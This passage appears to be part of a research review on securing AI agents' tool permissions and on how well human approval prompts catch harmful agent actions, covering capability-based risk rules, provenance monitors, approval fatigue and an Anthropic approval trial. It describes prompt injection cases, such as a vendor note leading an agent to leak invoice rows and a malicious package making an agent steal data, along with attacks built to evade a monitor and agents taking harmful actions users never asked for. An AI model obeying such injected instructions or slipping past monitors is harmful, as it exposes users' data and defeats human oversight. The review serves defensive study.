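### Checking capabilities instead of combinations

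The third premise is the weakest. Although some sequences are harmful, people don't have to examine every sequence, because most are harmless and the harmful ones have a lot in common.

In the 100 servers that Zha and colleagues sampled, the model made 9,871 judgements about whether one tool could feed another. Of these, 79% were negative, and the remaining 2,086 led to only 20 reports of harmful chains. At the reported price of about 0.04 cents per pair, a model could check all 8,010 pairs among 90 tools for a little over three dollars, and a person would then review only the suspicious ones.

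The filters that discard poorly supported suggestions also discard some real chains. With the filters off, the researchers confirmed 27 chains instead of 19, but had to review 96 reports. Checking pairs of tools is also not enough, since about 60% of the chain reports across all the servers involved three or four tools.

Another approach is to sort tools by what they make possible. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) identifies three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions hidden in a web page or email. An attacker can exploit this weakness, through what is called prompt injection, to make an agent with all three capabilities send out private data. Willison warns that MCP encourages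 people to mix tools from different sources, which can give an agent all three capabilities without their noticing. A single MCP server can also supply all three, as GitHub's official server did.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
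- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

Meta's version is broader than Willison's because it covers an attacker who deletes a database as well as one who copies it. An agent that needs all three properties should be supervised, for example by having a person approve its actions. In Meta's examples, a travel assistant searches the web and holds the customer's personal details, so it has to ask before it books or pays for anything. A research assistant browses freely but has no private data. A coding agent can change a company's internal systems but reads only material from trusted authors, so its developers can keep human approval to a minimum.

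By this test, the number of tool pairs is a poor guide to risk. An office assistant with fifty read-only tools has 2,450 ordered pairs, but it can't change anything or send anything out. An assistant with only a calendar and a mail tool has two, yet it may have all three properties, because outsiders can write the invitations in the calendar.

The work of sorting tools by capability grows in proportion to the number of tools. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) sorted 12,230 MCP tools this way in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, using capabilities very close to Willison's. A language model suggested labels and ran tests, and human reviewers checked the results. They confirmed at least one risky capability in 1,062 tools, or 8.7%. Of these, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. There are more than 37 million ways to choose one tool from each of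 those groups, and the reviewers didn't need to check these combinations individually.

The reviewers spent an average of 63 seconds per tool, 21 checking the suggested label and 42 checking the test results. At that pace, 90 tools would take about an hour and a half, close to the lower of the two estimates for reviewing them. The reviewers were looking for only one kind of harm, the theft of private data. Each further kind would need its own labels, which would multiply the work by the number of kinds of harm rather than by the number of tools.

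Schneider and colleagues at Microsoft automate a similar idea. Each tool has a label that includes how sensitive its data is, whether the data may leave the organisation and which networks the tool may use. When an agent uses several tools, the software combines their labels and applies the strictest restriction of each kind to the whole set. Adding a tool can never loosen the restrictions, so Schneider and colleagues argue that a reviewer needs to assess only the new tool, not the entire chain again. Combining all the labels at once also catches conflicts that checking tools in pairs would miss. For example, any two of three tools may have a permitted network in common even though no network is open to all three.

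The software also blocks a lot of legitimate work. In a test on a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies, its stricter mode blocked 79.2% of policy pairs and 95.5% of triples, and its looser mode blocked 42.5% and 60.5%. In both modes, the email policy was incompatible with every other policy, so an agent could not look something up in the company wiki and email the answer to a colleague. Schneider and colleagues point out that these rates depend on how an organisation labels its tools, and they recommend splitting long tasks into smaller chains. But someone has to split the tasks, which adds to the work of setting up permissions.

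These labels, like MCP's own, work poorly for general-purpose tools. Only two tools in Zhao's collection had all three risky capabilities, and one of them was for running commands. The employer has to remove such a tool, confine it, or ask a person about individual actions.

Meta also warns that an agent can satisfy the Rule of Two and still make mistakes or have excessive privileges. The rule addresses prompt injection, and Meta presents it as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse such attacks. Models may be getting closer to that. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes tests that Anthropic commissioned in 2026, in which all 720 attempts failed against three of its models running in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation and still prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

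### Violations that depend on earlier steps

Some jobs require a combination of actions that could do harm. For example, an assistant that prepares reports for an outside auditor has to read private accounts and send email. If the employer allows both, the remaining problem is to identify which emails should not be sent.

Hossain and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy individual invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for approval to send the file to the auditor. The mail tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name. Sending the file would break the user's restriction only because the agent copied invoice rows into it several steps earlier.

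A reviewer can recognise a cumulative violation only by relating the proposed action to earlier events or to the origins of a file. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is evident from the action itself, so a conventional approval prompt may be enough to reveal it.

To find out how much the history helps, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave them requests from agents to approve or refuse. The tasks involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing, and some ran to 12 steps. Each volunteer judged six legitimate and six harmful requests, which made 960 decisions in all. Twenty volunteers used each of four interfaces:

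- a conventional prompt with a short description of the action;
- a prompt that also gave the exact details of the action, such as the file and the recipient;
- a log that added the user's original instructions and every earlier step in order of time;
- a "Cumulative Consent Ledger", which contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the consequence of the action.

The ledger displayed the user's restriction word for word, followed by the pending action beside the file's history. Above the buttons, reviewers could read a short statement that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. They could also open the events the statement was based on. The ledger never labelled the action a violation, so reviewers had to decide that themselves.

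| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Volunteers with the conventional prompt approved more than half of the harmful requests. With the ledger, they approved fewer than a quarter but took about twice as long. With the log alone, they approved 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from having more information.

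Whether the ledger works better than the log is much less certain. Volunteers approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, the researchers estimated that the ledger reduced approvals of harmful requests by 7.9 percentage points. Their 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true effect, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger could be much better than the log or slightly worse. When violations depended on links across several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each interface.

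For the office worker with 200 prompts a day, moving from the conventional prompt to the ledger would increase daily review time from 54 minutes to about 1 hour 51 minutes. If she behaved like the volunteers, she would also wrongly refuse about 28 legitimate requests a day instead of 17, and somebody would have to sort out each one. That difference comes from only seven decisions out of 120, so it may be chance. The volunteers also had reason to be suspicious because they saw a harmful request half the time, whereas she might go weeks without one.

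### A record of where each file came from

The volunteers always saw accurate statements about consequences. In real use, software has to work out the consequences. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor for this separately, without human reviewers.

The monitor records what each tool actually does and ignores the agent's description. When the agent creates a file, the monitor attaches a record of where its contents came from, and later copies inherit that record. Before an important action, it checks whether the way the agent produced the outgoing file complies with the user's restriction. Knowing only the file's origins would not be enough in the invoice case, because legitimate totals also come from the raw rows.

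This design avoids much of the combinatorial problem. In a run of 12 steps, a reviewer might have to connect any of 66 pairs of steps. The monitor doesn't go through these pairs, because each file carries a summary of its own history. A check took a median of 24 milliseconds and needed no call to a language model.

The researchers tested the monitor at 120 points where an agent was about to break a restriction. It raised an alert at 107 of them (89.2%), missed seven, and returned "unknown" for six because it lacked the evidence to decide. It caught 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. When the researchers removed its record of earlier steps, it caught only 16 of the 80 cumulative violations. It raised five false alerts at 120 points where the action was legitimate.

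In another test, the monitor could also block actions automatically, including those it marked "unknown". Two agents built on small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, each went through 120 runs containing an attack. Blocking reduced the number of runs with harmful actions from 52 to 6 for the Llama agent and from 58 to 7 for the Qwen agent. With blocking, each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

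These results depend on a complete record of what the tools did. When the researchers withheld part of it, the monitor caught only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and when unknown cases were blocked, only 76.7% of legitimate tasks were completed. The monitor caught 60 of the 80 when attacks were designed to get around it. A complete record is harder to keep for an agent with a shell, because a single command can read and merge dozens of files without a separate tool call for each.

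## Approval fatigue: why repeated requests get less attention

Each volunteer who tested Hossain's interfaces judged 12 requests in about 20 minutes, but an employee with an office assistant may answer 200 prompts a day for months. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention to approval prompts as more of them arrive. It lowers the employee's detection rate, even if she knows as much as before and the prompts contain the same information.

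### Four explanations for a high approval rate

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that users of Claude Code approve 93% of permission prompts, and links the figure to approval fatigue. But the figure alone doesn't show that anyone has stopped paying attention, because if one request in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests.

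A high approval rate has at least three possible explanations besides fatigue. The reviewer may rightly trust the agent because most of its requests are safe, she may not understand what she is approving, or she may be in a hurry. An employer could tell these apart by planting a few harmful requests among the real ones, making sure they can't run, and recording which ones the reviewer stops. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting such errors, which they call canaries.

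| Explanation | What the employer would see |
|---|---|
| Approval fatigue | The reviewer stops planted requests at first, misses more as prompts accumulate, and improves after a break |
| Justified trust | She approves routine requests quickly but still stops the planted ones |
| Not understanding | She misses planted requests from the first day and can't explain what they would do, even with plenty of time |
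| Time pressure | She misses planted requests near a deadline and stops them when it has passed, with the same number of prompts |

Review time alone is less informative, because people also get faster as they learn to recognise routine requests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers slow down for complicated operations and ask for more information when more is at stake. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve their score. Planting harmful requests as a test also makes such requests more common, which may keep reviewers more alert than they would otherwise be.

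### Habituation to repeated warnings

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. According to the theory, the brain compares each new warning with a memory of earlier ones and pays less attention if the two match. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tested this in a brain scanner and then on people's own phones.

Fifteen people spent about half an hour a day in a brain scanner for five days while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Each day they saw 20 security warnings four times each in the same form, and another 20 whose colour, symbol or animation changed each time. Activity in the brain's visual-processing regions fell as the warnings were repeated. On average, people's eyes came to rest on 9.1 points of a warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight. It fell more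 slowly for the warnings that changed.

The people in the scanner only had to rate how severe each warning was, while the 102 students in the phone experiment had to decide whether to install apps. On each of 15 weekdays they chose three apps to install and rank, and before each installation they saw a list of what the app would be able to do. The researchers had told them to refuse any app that could delete their photos, record audio at any time, sell their browsing data or charge purchases to their credit card. Students whose warnings always looked the same refused 87% of these risky apps at the start and 55% after three weeks. Among students whose warnings kept changing in appearance, the rate fell only from 87% to 76%.

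This is strong evidence for habituation because the experiment's design addresses most other explanations. The students had passed a quiz on the forbidden permissions and still rated them about 6 out of 7 for concern when the experiment ended, so they hadn't forgotten what the warnings meant. They saw only about five warnings a day, and more than a third listed a forbidden permission, so risky apps weren't rare. Students may have learned that nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app, but this doesn't explain the 21-point gap between the two groups, because the researchers assigned students at random and both groups could learn it.

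Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings*, which reports two field experiments and one brain-imaging study, finds that people who grow used to ordinary notifications pay less attention to security warnings. This can happen even if they can consciously tell the two apart. An employee who approves a hundred harmless file searches may therefore pay less attention when the same box appears with a command that deletes the files.

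### Permissions that people never read or understood

In 2011, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and watched another 25 choose and install apps. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation. Their paper, *Android Permissions*, reports that only about 17% of each group looked at the list.

The laboratory sessions suggest that fatigue was a minor part of this. Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could classify, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about them but didn't look, and ten had never noticed the list. Fatigue would cause people who used to read permissions to stop, but only three people volunteered that this had happened to them. About 90% of apps displayed such a list, and one woman said she had gradually stopped worrying about access to her location because so many apps requested it.

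Many of those who did read the list would have understood it only partly, if at all. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents answered three multiple-choice questions about permissions correctly. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, though 53% of answers included at least one correct option. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as chose the right answer.

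Fewer prompts would not have helped the people who misread them from the start, and they would not help an office worker who can't read shell commands. She needs a description she can understand, a narrower tool, or a colleague who knows what the command does.

### Alerts that rarely say anything useful

Hospital software interrupts doctors with drug warnings and reminders about recommended care, and doctors dismiss most of them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compared two explanations. One was desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect as a doctor keeps seeing it. The other was overload, in which doctors receive so many uninformative alerts that they struggle to pick out the useful ones.

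A study of three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York found that the likelihood of a clinician accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder received per visit. It also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. The number of patients and visits made no clear difference, which suggests that a heavy workload alone was not responsible.

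The results support overload more than desensitisation. Ancker and colleagues also followed six newly introduced reminders and found no general decline in acceptance over time. Acceptance fell after an early peak for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients seen late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample, and the clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may already have been used to the format. In an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

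None of these figures is a detection rate, because doctors often have good reason to dismiss an alert and nobody checked which dismissals were mistakes. The clinicians who received more reminders may also have differed from the others in unrecorded ways.

Web browser warnings show a similar pattern on a much larger scale. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports data on more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Chrome warned users when a site's certificate didn't properly prove its identity. The most common of these warnings was for a certificate from an untrusted issuer. It made up 56% of the total, and users continued to the site 82% of the time. Expired certificates made up 18%, and users continued 57% of the time. Users also clicked through the more common warning faster. About half of those click-throughs happened within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7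 seconds for expired certificates.

Akhawe and Felt consider this consistent with fatigue, but it is also consistent with justified trust. Many certificate warnings are false alarms caused by badly configured websites, and someone who visits the same harmless site every morning has good reason to continue past the warning. The data can't separate the two explanations because nobody knows which warnings involved a real attack.

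People who receive too many useless alarms may also switch them off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review covering 48 studies of alerts, found mostly negative effects in 30 of them, and in some cases staff had disabled or avoided the alarms. Someone with an agent can do the equivalent by granting blanket approval, and then she no longer sees the prompts that might have caught her attention.

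### What a reviewer learns when harm is rare

If 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 99.9% of the time. A careful colleague who stops 90% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 1% of safe ones is right only 99.0% of the time. The colleague is far more useful, but her mistakes are more frequent and easier to see, because a wrong refusal interrupts somebody's work at once, while a wrong approval may go unnoticed for months.

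A reviewer's suspicions are also less reliable when harmful requests are rare. Suppose an unfamiliar recipient is ten times as common in harmful requests as in safe ones. If half of all requests were harmful, as they were for Hossain's volunteers, a request with an unfamiliar recipient would be harmful about 91% of the time. If only 1 in 1,000 were harmful, that would fall to about 1%, and the employee would investigate about 99 false alarms for each harmful request.

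Ancker and colleagues suggest that responses to alerts may reflect probability matching, in which people act on a signal about as often as acting turns out to be useful. A reviewer who did this would examine very few requests closely and could not ensure that the harmful one was among them. Her experience would keep confirming that approval is the right answer. This would be a sensible way to save time if the risks were trivial, but it is a poor way to guard against the one command in a thousand that erases a customer database.

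Wider permissions can lower the base rate of harmful requests by adding routine ones. Suppose an assistant asks an employee to approve 40 emails a day and one in 200 is harmful, so the employee sees a harmful request about once a week. The employer then gives the assistant a shell and requires approval for every command. This adds 160 requests a day, mostly to list or read files, and one in 4,000 of these requests is harmful. The number of harmful requests rises by 20%, but the base rate falls from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 830.

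The extra prompts may then make the employee worse at checking email. If her detection rate for harmful emails falls from 50% to 40%, the company misses 20% more of them, even though nobody has changed the mail settings. An employer who assesses the shell only by the harm its commands might do will overlook the additional missed emails.

A wider grant can also raise the base rate of harmful commands. This would happen if more than one in 200 of the new commands were harmful. The employee would then have more reason to pay attention, but also more harmful commands to catch.

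### What developers say about approving requests

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one description of how they handled requests. About 48% of the 107 said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The researchers think the true share is probably higher, since people tend not to notice or admit such a change.

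The interviews contain examples of each explanation for high approval rates. One person worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept making similar requests, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said a three-hour deadline left no time to read anything. A third understood the agent's output but not how it worked underneath. Others relaxed because the agent was confined to a sandbox, which may be reasonable.

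The survey also shows that attention doesn't fall equally for all requests. About 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. That is a good way to divide limited attention as long as harmful requests look unusual, but it would do little against an attack like the one in Hossain's invoice example, where the final request looked ordinary.

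The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, and the researchers recruited them through professional contacts and social media. Their answers are also not fully consistent, since 70% said in response to another question that they pay close attention to permissions, far more than the 48% who said they read requests carefully. The survey is better evidence that fatigue is a familiar experience than of how many harmful requests people approve because of it.

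Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals are weak evidence of a user's preference, which matters for software that learns from its users' decisions. Someone who has clicked "allow" on the same request fifty times may have been tired or rushing to finish. If the software infers that she wants the request approved automatically from then on, it could turn a temporary lapse of attention into a lasting permission.

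### Reliance on an agent that is usually right

A browser warning advises the user to stop, whereas an agent's approval request proposes going ahead. That leaves the reviewer open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Approval prompts always present the agent's choice first, and Mitchell and colleagues also point to anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view.

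A good track record adds to the problem. In Salerno's survey, 32% of respondents said they oversee an agent less closely once it has performed reliably. That may be justified for ordinary mistakes, but a hundred successful tasks are little evidence of what the agent will do when it encounters hidden instructions in an email, and a reviewer who has relaxed is less likely to notice if it follows them.

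Mitchell and colleagues go further and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. People learn to spot mistakes in a job by doing it. When a machine takes over the routine work, they get less practice and lose track of the details, but they still have to step in when something unusual goes wrong. They become less prepared for these cases, where they are needed most, as the machine becomes able to do more.

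Lost skill needs different remedies from approval fatigue. In Vance's experiments, a day without warnings restored some attention, but rest won't bring back a reviewer's ability to read database commands if she hasn't written any for a year. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend regular work without AI as well as breaks and rotating duties.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's reactions and may treat an approval as a sign of success. If tired reviewers approve plans that are short, fluent and confident, training could teach agents to write such plans, which would make careful review even less likely.

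The evidence for this wider argument is much less direct than the evidence for habituation. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on people who wrote essays with language models or relied on chatbots, along with developers' accounts of supervising coding agents. These sources give good reason to worry about lost skills, but the feedback loop is a hypothesis because they don't measure how many harmful actions an experienced reviewer misses after a year with an agent.

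Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas a person overseeing an agent has to authorise its actions while following a plan with many steps. This is a convincing reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it leaves open whether training and practice can help.

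### How much better design can help

Fatigue is more severe for some warnings than for others. Akhawe and Felt found that users clicked through only 7% of Firefox's malware warnings, compared with 70% of Chrome's certificate warnings. Nearly all the malware warnings were genuine, so users had little reason to learn to ignore them. This is good evidence that people don't dismiss every warning that interrupts them.

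Extra clicks seem to do little to stop people from bypassing warnings. Chrome users bypassed malware warnings more often than Firefox users, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox only one. About 85% of people who reached the final dialog of Firefox's three-click certificate warning confirmed. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision and carry it through. If so, adding a second "Are you sure?" to an approval prompt would add review time but prevent little harm.

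Showing fewer repeated warnings is more promising. In *A Week to Remember*, Weinberger and Felt randomly assigned Chrome users to six policies for how long the browser would remember a decision to ignore a certificate warning. Across 1.6 million warnings, users heeded 56% to 70% of them, depending on the policy.

Some of that difference may come from how many warnings are counted rather than from better attention. Akhawe and Felt describe someone who leaves one suspicious website but visits another nine times despite its warning. If the browser warns her every time, she ignores nine warnings out of ten. If it stores her first decision, she ignores one out of two, although she has visited the same sites. Storing decisions for longer also risks prolonging the effect of a mistaken one. Weinberger and Felt therefore looked for a policy that reduced false alarms without making mistakes permanent,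 and Chrome adopted their proposal to store decisions for a limited time.

In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, Malkin and Egelman (2018) asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about real warnings as they appeared. Users ignored warnings for many reasons that depended on the situation, and no single failure, such as habituation, dominated. This is further evidence that fatigue doesn't explain everything. However, habituation is largely unconscious, so people may give a sensible reason for a click without knowing that they paid less attention than they used to.

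The timing of an agent's approval prompts is part of their design. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reports that hospital staff typically dismissed alerts that popped up when they opened a patient's chart for another reason. An approval prompt can similarly interrupt an employee who is writing a report.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action can be undone and give stronger warnings when it can't. *The Fog of Warnings* supports giving such warnings a distinct appearance or requiring a different kind of response, so that people don't treat them like routine messages. This depends on software that can identify serious requests and an employer who keeps the special warning rare. Vance's students saw about five warnings a day, and even though the warnings' appearance changed, the share of risky apps they refused fell by 11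 percentage points in three weeks.

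## How many harmful actions human reviewers catch

An employer who relies on approval prompts needs to know what share of harmful actions the reviewer catches, and can measure this directly by planting harmful requests. Anthropic did this with Claude Code before August 2026. That month, it made auto mode the default for Pro, Max and Team subscribers. In auto mode, a model checks the agent's actions.

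### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers worked with the agent in a test environment and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

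The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6% (95% confidence interval about 11.5% to 15.7%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
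| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were least useful where auto mode had failed.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. An office worker who gets 200 prompts spread evenly over an eight-hour day would reach the fiftieth in two hours.

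These rates affect whether a prompt is worth its cost. In the earlier invented example, a 50-cent review by someone who stopped half of the harmful actions was worthwhile if a harmful action did more than $10,000 of damage on average. That threshold rises to about $37,000 if the reviewer stops 13.6% of them, and to $100,000 if the reviewer stops 5%.

Anthropic also reports that in ordinary work, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Users may reject a safe plan because they want something else, so the 39% isn't a detection rate, but it does show that they don't approve everything automatically. Plans are written in ordinary language, so a user who can't read a shell command can still tell when a plan isn't what she asked for.

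### Reasons to doubt the 13.6%

The testers had little reason to protect the system they worked on because it held none of their own code, so they may have approved commands they would refuse at work. The 13.6% catch rate may therefore be too low for real projects. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, which would make the figure too high. The trial can't show which effect was larger.

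Evidence from real work is indirect. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, the share was 2.4%. So people sometimes approve seriously harmful actions in real work. But these figures leave out the harmful actions that users refused, and people who used different modes may have been doing different work.

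Because each tester saw only one harmful prompt, the average catch rate could mean that one tester in seven reads every prompt and the rest read none, or that everyone reads about one prompt in seven. An employer should look for careful reviewers in the first case and should probably cut the number of prompts in the second. Showing each tester several harmful prompts would help distinguish the two cases, though testers might guess the purpose after the first.

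The fall from 17% to 5% could reflect fatigue, a change in the mix of testers, or both. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when to make the swap, or how many testers had passed 50 prompts by then. Testers who click through prompts quickly see more of them, so they may have been more common in the late group. For example, if careful testers stopped 20% of dangerous commands and hasty ones stopped none, however long they worked, detection would fall from 17% to 5% if careful testers made up 85% of the early group and 25% of the late group.

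A shift that large probably isn't the whole explanation. In Vance's phone experiment, where everyone followed the same schedule, people refused risky apps less often with repetition. But to measure how much of the decline is due to fatigue, a trial would have to put the harmful prompt at a random position and keep every tester working until it appeared.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results a week before the new default took effect. That default suits a company that wants customers to leave its models running for hours. The vendor's role guards against some bias, but Anthropic's account doesn't list the dangerous commands or report how often testers refused safe ones. Without the list, outsiders can't judge whether the commands happened to be the kind that auto mode handles best. Without the refusal rate, they can't tell how much the 13.6% reflects testers'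 judgment, because a tester who refused one prompt in seven at random would have caught about the same share.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's), Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still let 11% of the commands through. He worries more about attacks that use ordinary-looking commands. In his example, instructions in a malicious software package tell the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests, and the program that fetches them steals the user's data. He doesn't see how any version of auto mode could prevent this. A person at an approval prompt would probably miss it too, and the trial didn't test such cases because its commands were clearly dangerous.

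By early December 2026, no outside team appears to have repeated the trial.

### Silent defects in an agent's code

The closest independent evidence comes from people reviewing finished code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave each of 36 programmers a coding agent and six short Python tasks. The agent's first solution was correct in two tasks, visibly faulty in two and silently faulty in two. Visibly faulty solutions failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. Silently faulty solutions passed the checks but broke a written requirement, as in a billing task where the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

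Programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate depended heavily on the task. Nine of 12 programmers fixed the billing defect, but only one of 12 fixed a defect that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, although those groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

Most of the misses happened even though the programmer had made an effort to check the work. In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmer checked more than the required minimum. In 40, the checks addressed a risk specific to the task, and in 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but programmers recognised the defect in only 30 of those. Many of the others had rerun the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work.

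When programmers missed a defect and rated their confidence, they chose 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. This is a reason to be cautious about how attentive people say they are in surveys such as that of Salerno and colleagues, because people can make a real effort and still miss a defect.

In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though the longer figure includes the repair. Heart and breathing measures, recorded by a watch, didn't distinguish successes from failures. Eye movements, tracked with smart glasses, differed on average, but the differences mostly disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared a programmer's own successes and failures. The share of time spent not typing, a much simpler measure, distinguished them better. It was 62% when programmers resolved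 a defect and 43% when they missed one. They may have been reading when they weren't typing.

Unlike the detection rate in Anthropic's trial, the programmers' rate rose, from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second. Between rounds they saw the results of their first three solutions, so many learned that they had missed a defect. Anthropic's testers saw no harmful prompt before the one used to measure detection, so they had no earlier miss to learn from.

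Seeing a visible failure may also have made programmers briefly more attentive. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visibly faulty solution, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. This evidence is weak because the second figure comes from only six people. If the effect is real, reviewers get few reminders to look closely when an agent is nearly always right.

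### Does rarity explain the low rate?

If people miss harmful actions because they seldom see any, studies where such actions are more common should report better detection. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people supervise an agent through a simulated day in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond the user's request. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 303 people three tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised in all three, and later asked whether anything had seemed unusual.

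| Study | Share of cases that were harmful or faulty | Share that people caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One prompt in each session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Two of six tasks silently faulty, two visibly faulty | 39% of silent defects |
| Yan | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% when people approved every action |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 requests | 45.0% with a conventional prompt, 75.8% with the Cumulative Consent Ledger |
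| Li and colleagues | Every task | 8.6% noticed anything unusual after a one-time warning |

In Anthropic's trial, harm was rare and detection was poor, but the rest of the table doesn't follow a simple pattern. Li's participants had the lowest detection rate, even though every task contained an attack. They didn't know this, so the high base rate could hardly have made them more alert. Nobody asked them to approve individual actions either. Even an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output looked suspicious raised their detection rate only to 25%.

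Detection also varies widely between types of action, even when the base rate is the same. Yan's participants approved 88.2% of the agent's requests to call the airport and confirm a flight, but only 20.6% of its requests to post publicly that the user was travelling. Many people would consider the phone call helpful, so some of the "misses" in that study may be reasonable decisions.

Better evidence on rarity comes from experiments that vary how often targets appear but keep the task the same. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that people found 58% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 40% when a tenth did. In an artificial baggage-screening task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target was cut from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers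 also miss more targets when targets are rare. In their work, targets can appear in well under 1% of cases, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

Rarity seems to make people more reluctant to report a target, without making them much worse at recognising one. In the visual search experiment, people found a smaller share of the targets when targets were rare, but they also raised fewer false alarms, on 0.4% of empty images instead of 2%. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell targets from non-targets from their readiness to report a target. By its standard measure, ability barely changed, since the averages give about 2.3 when targets were common and 2.4 when they were rare.

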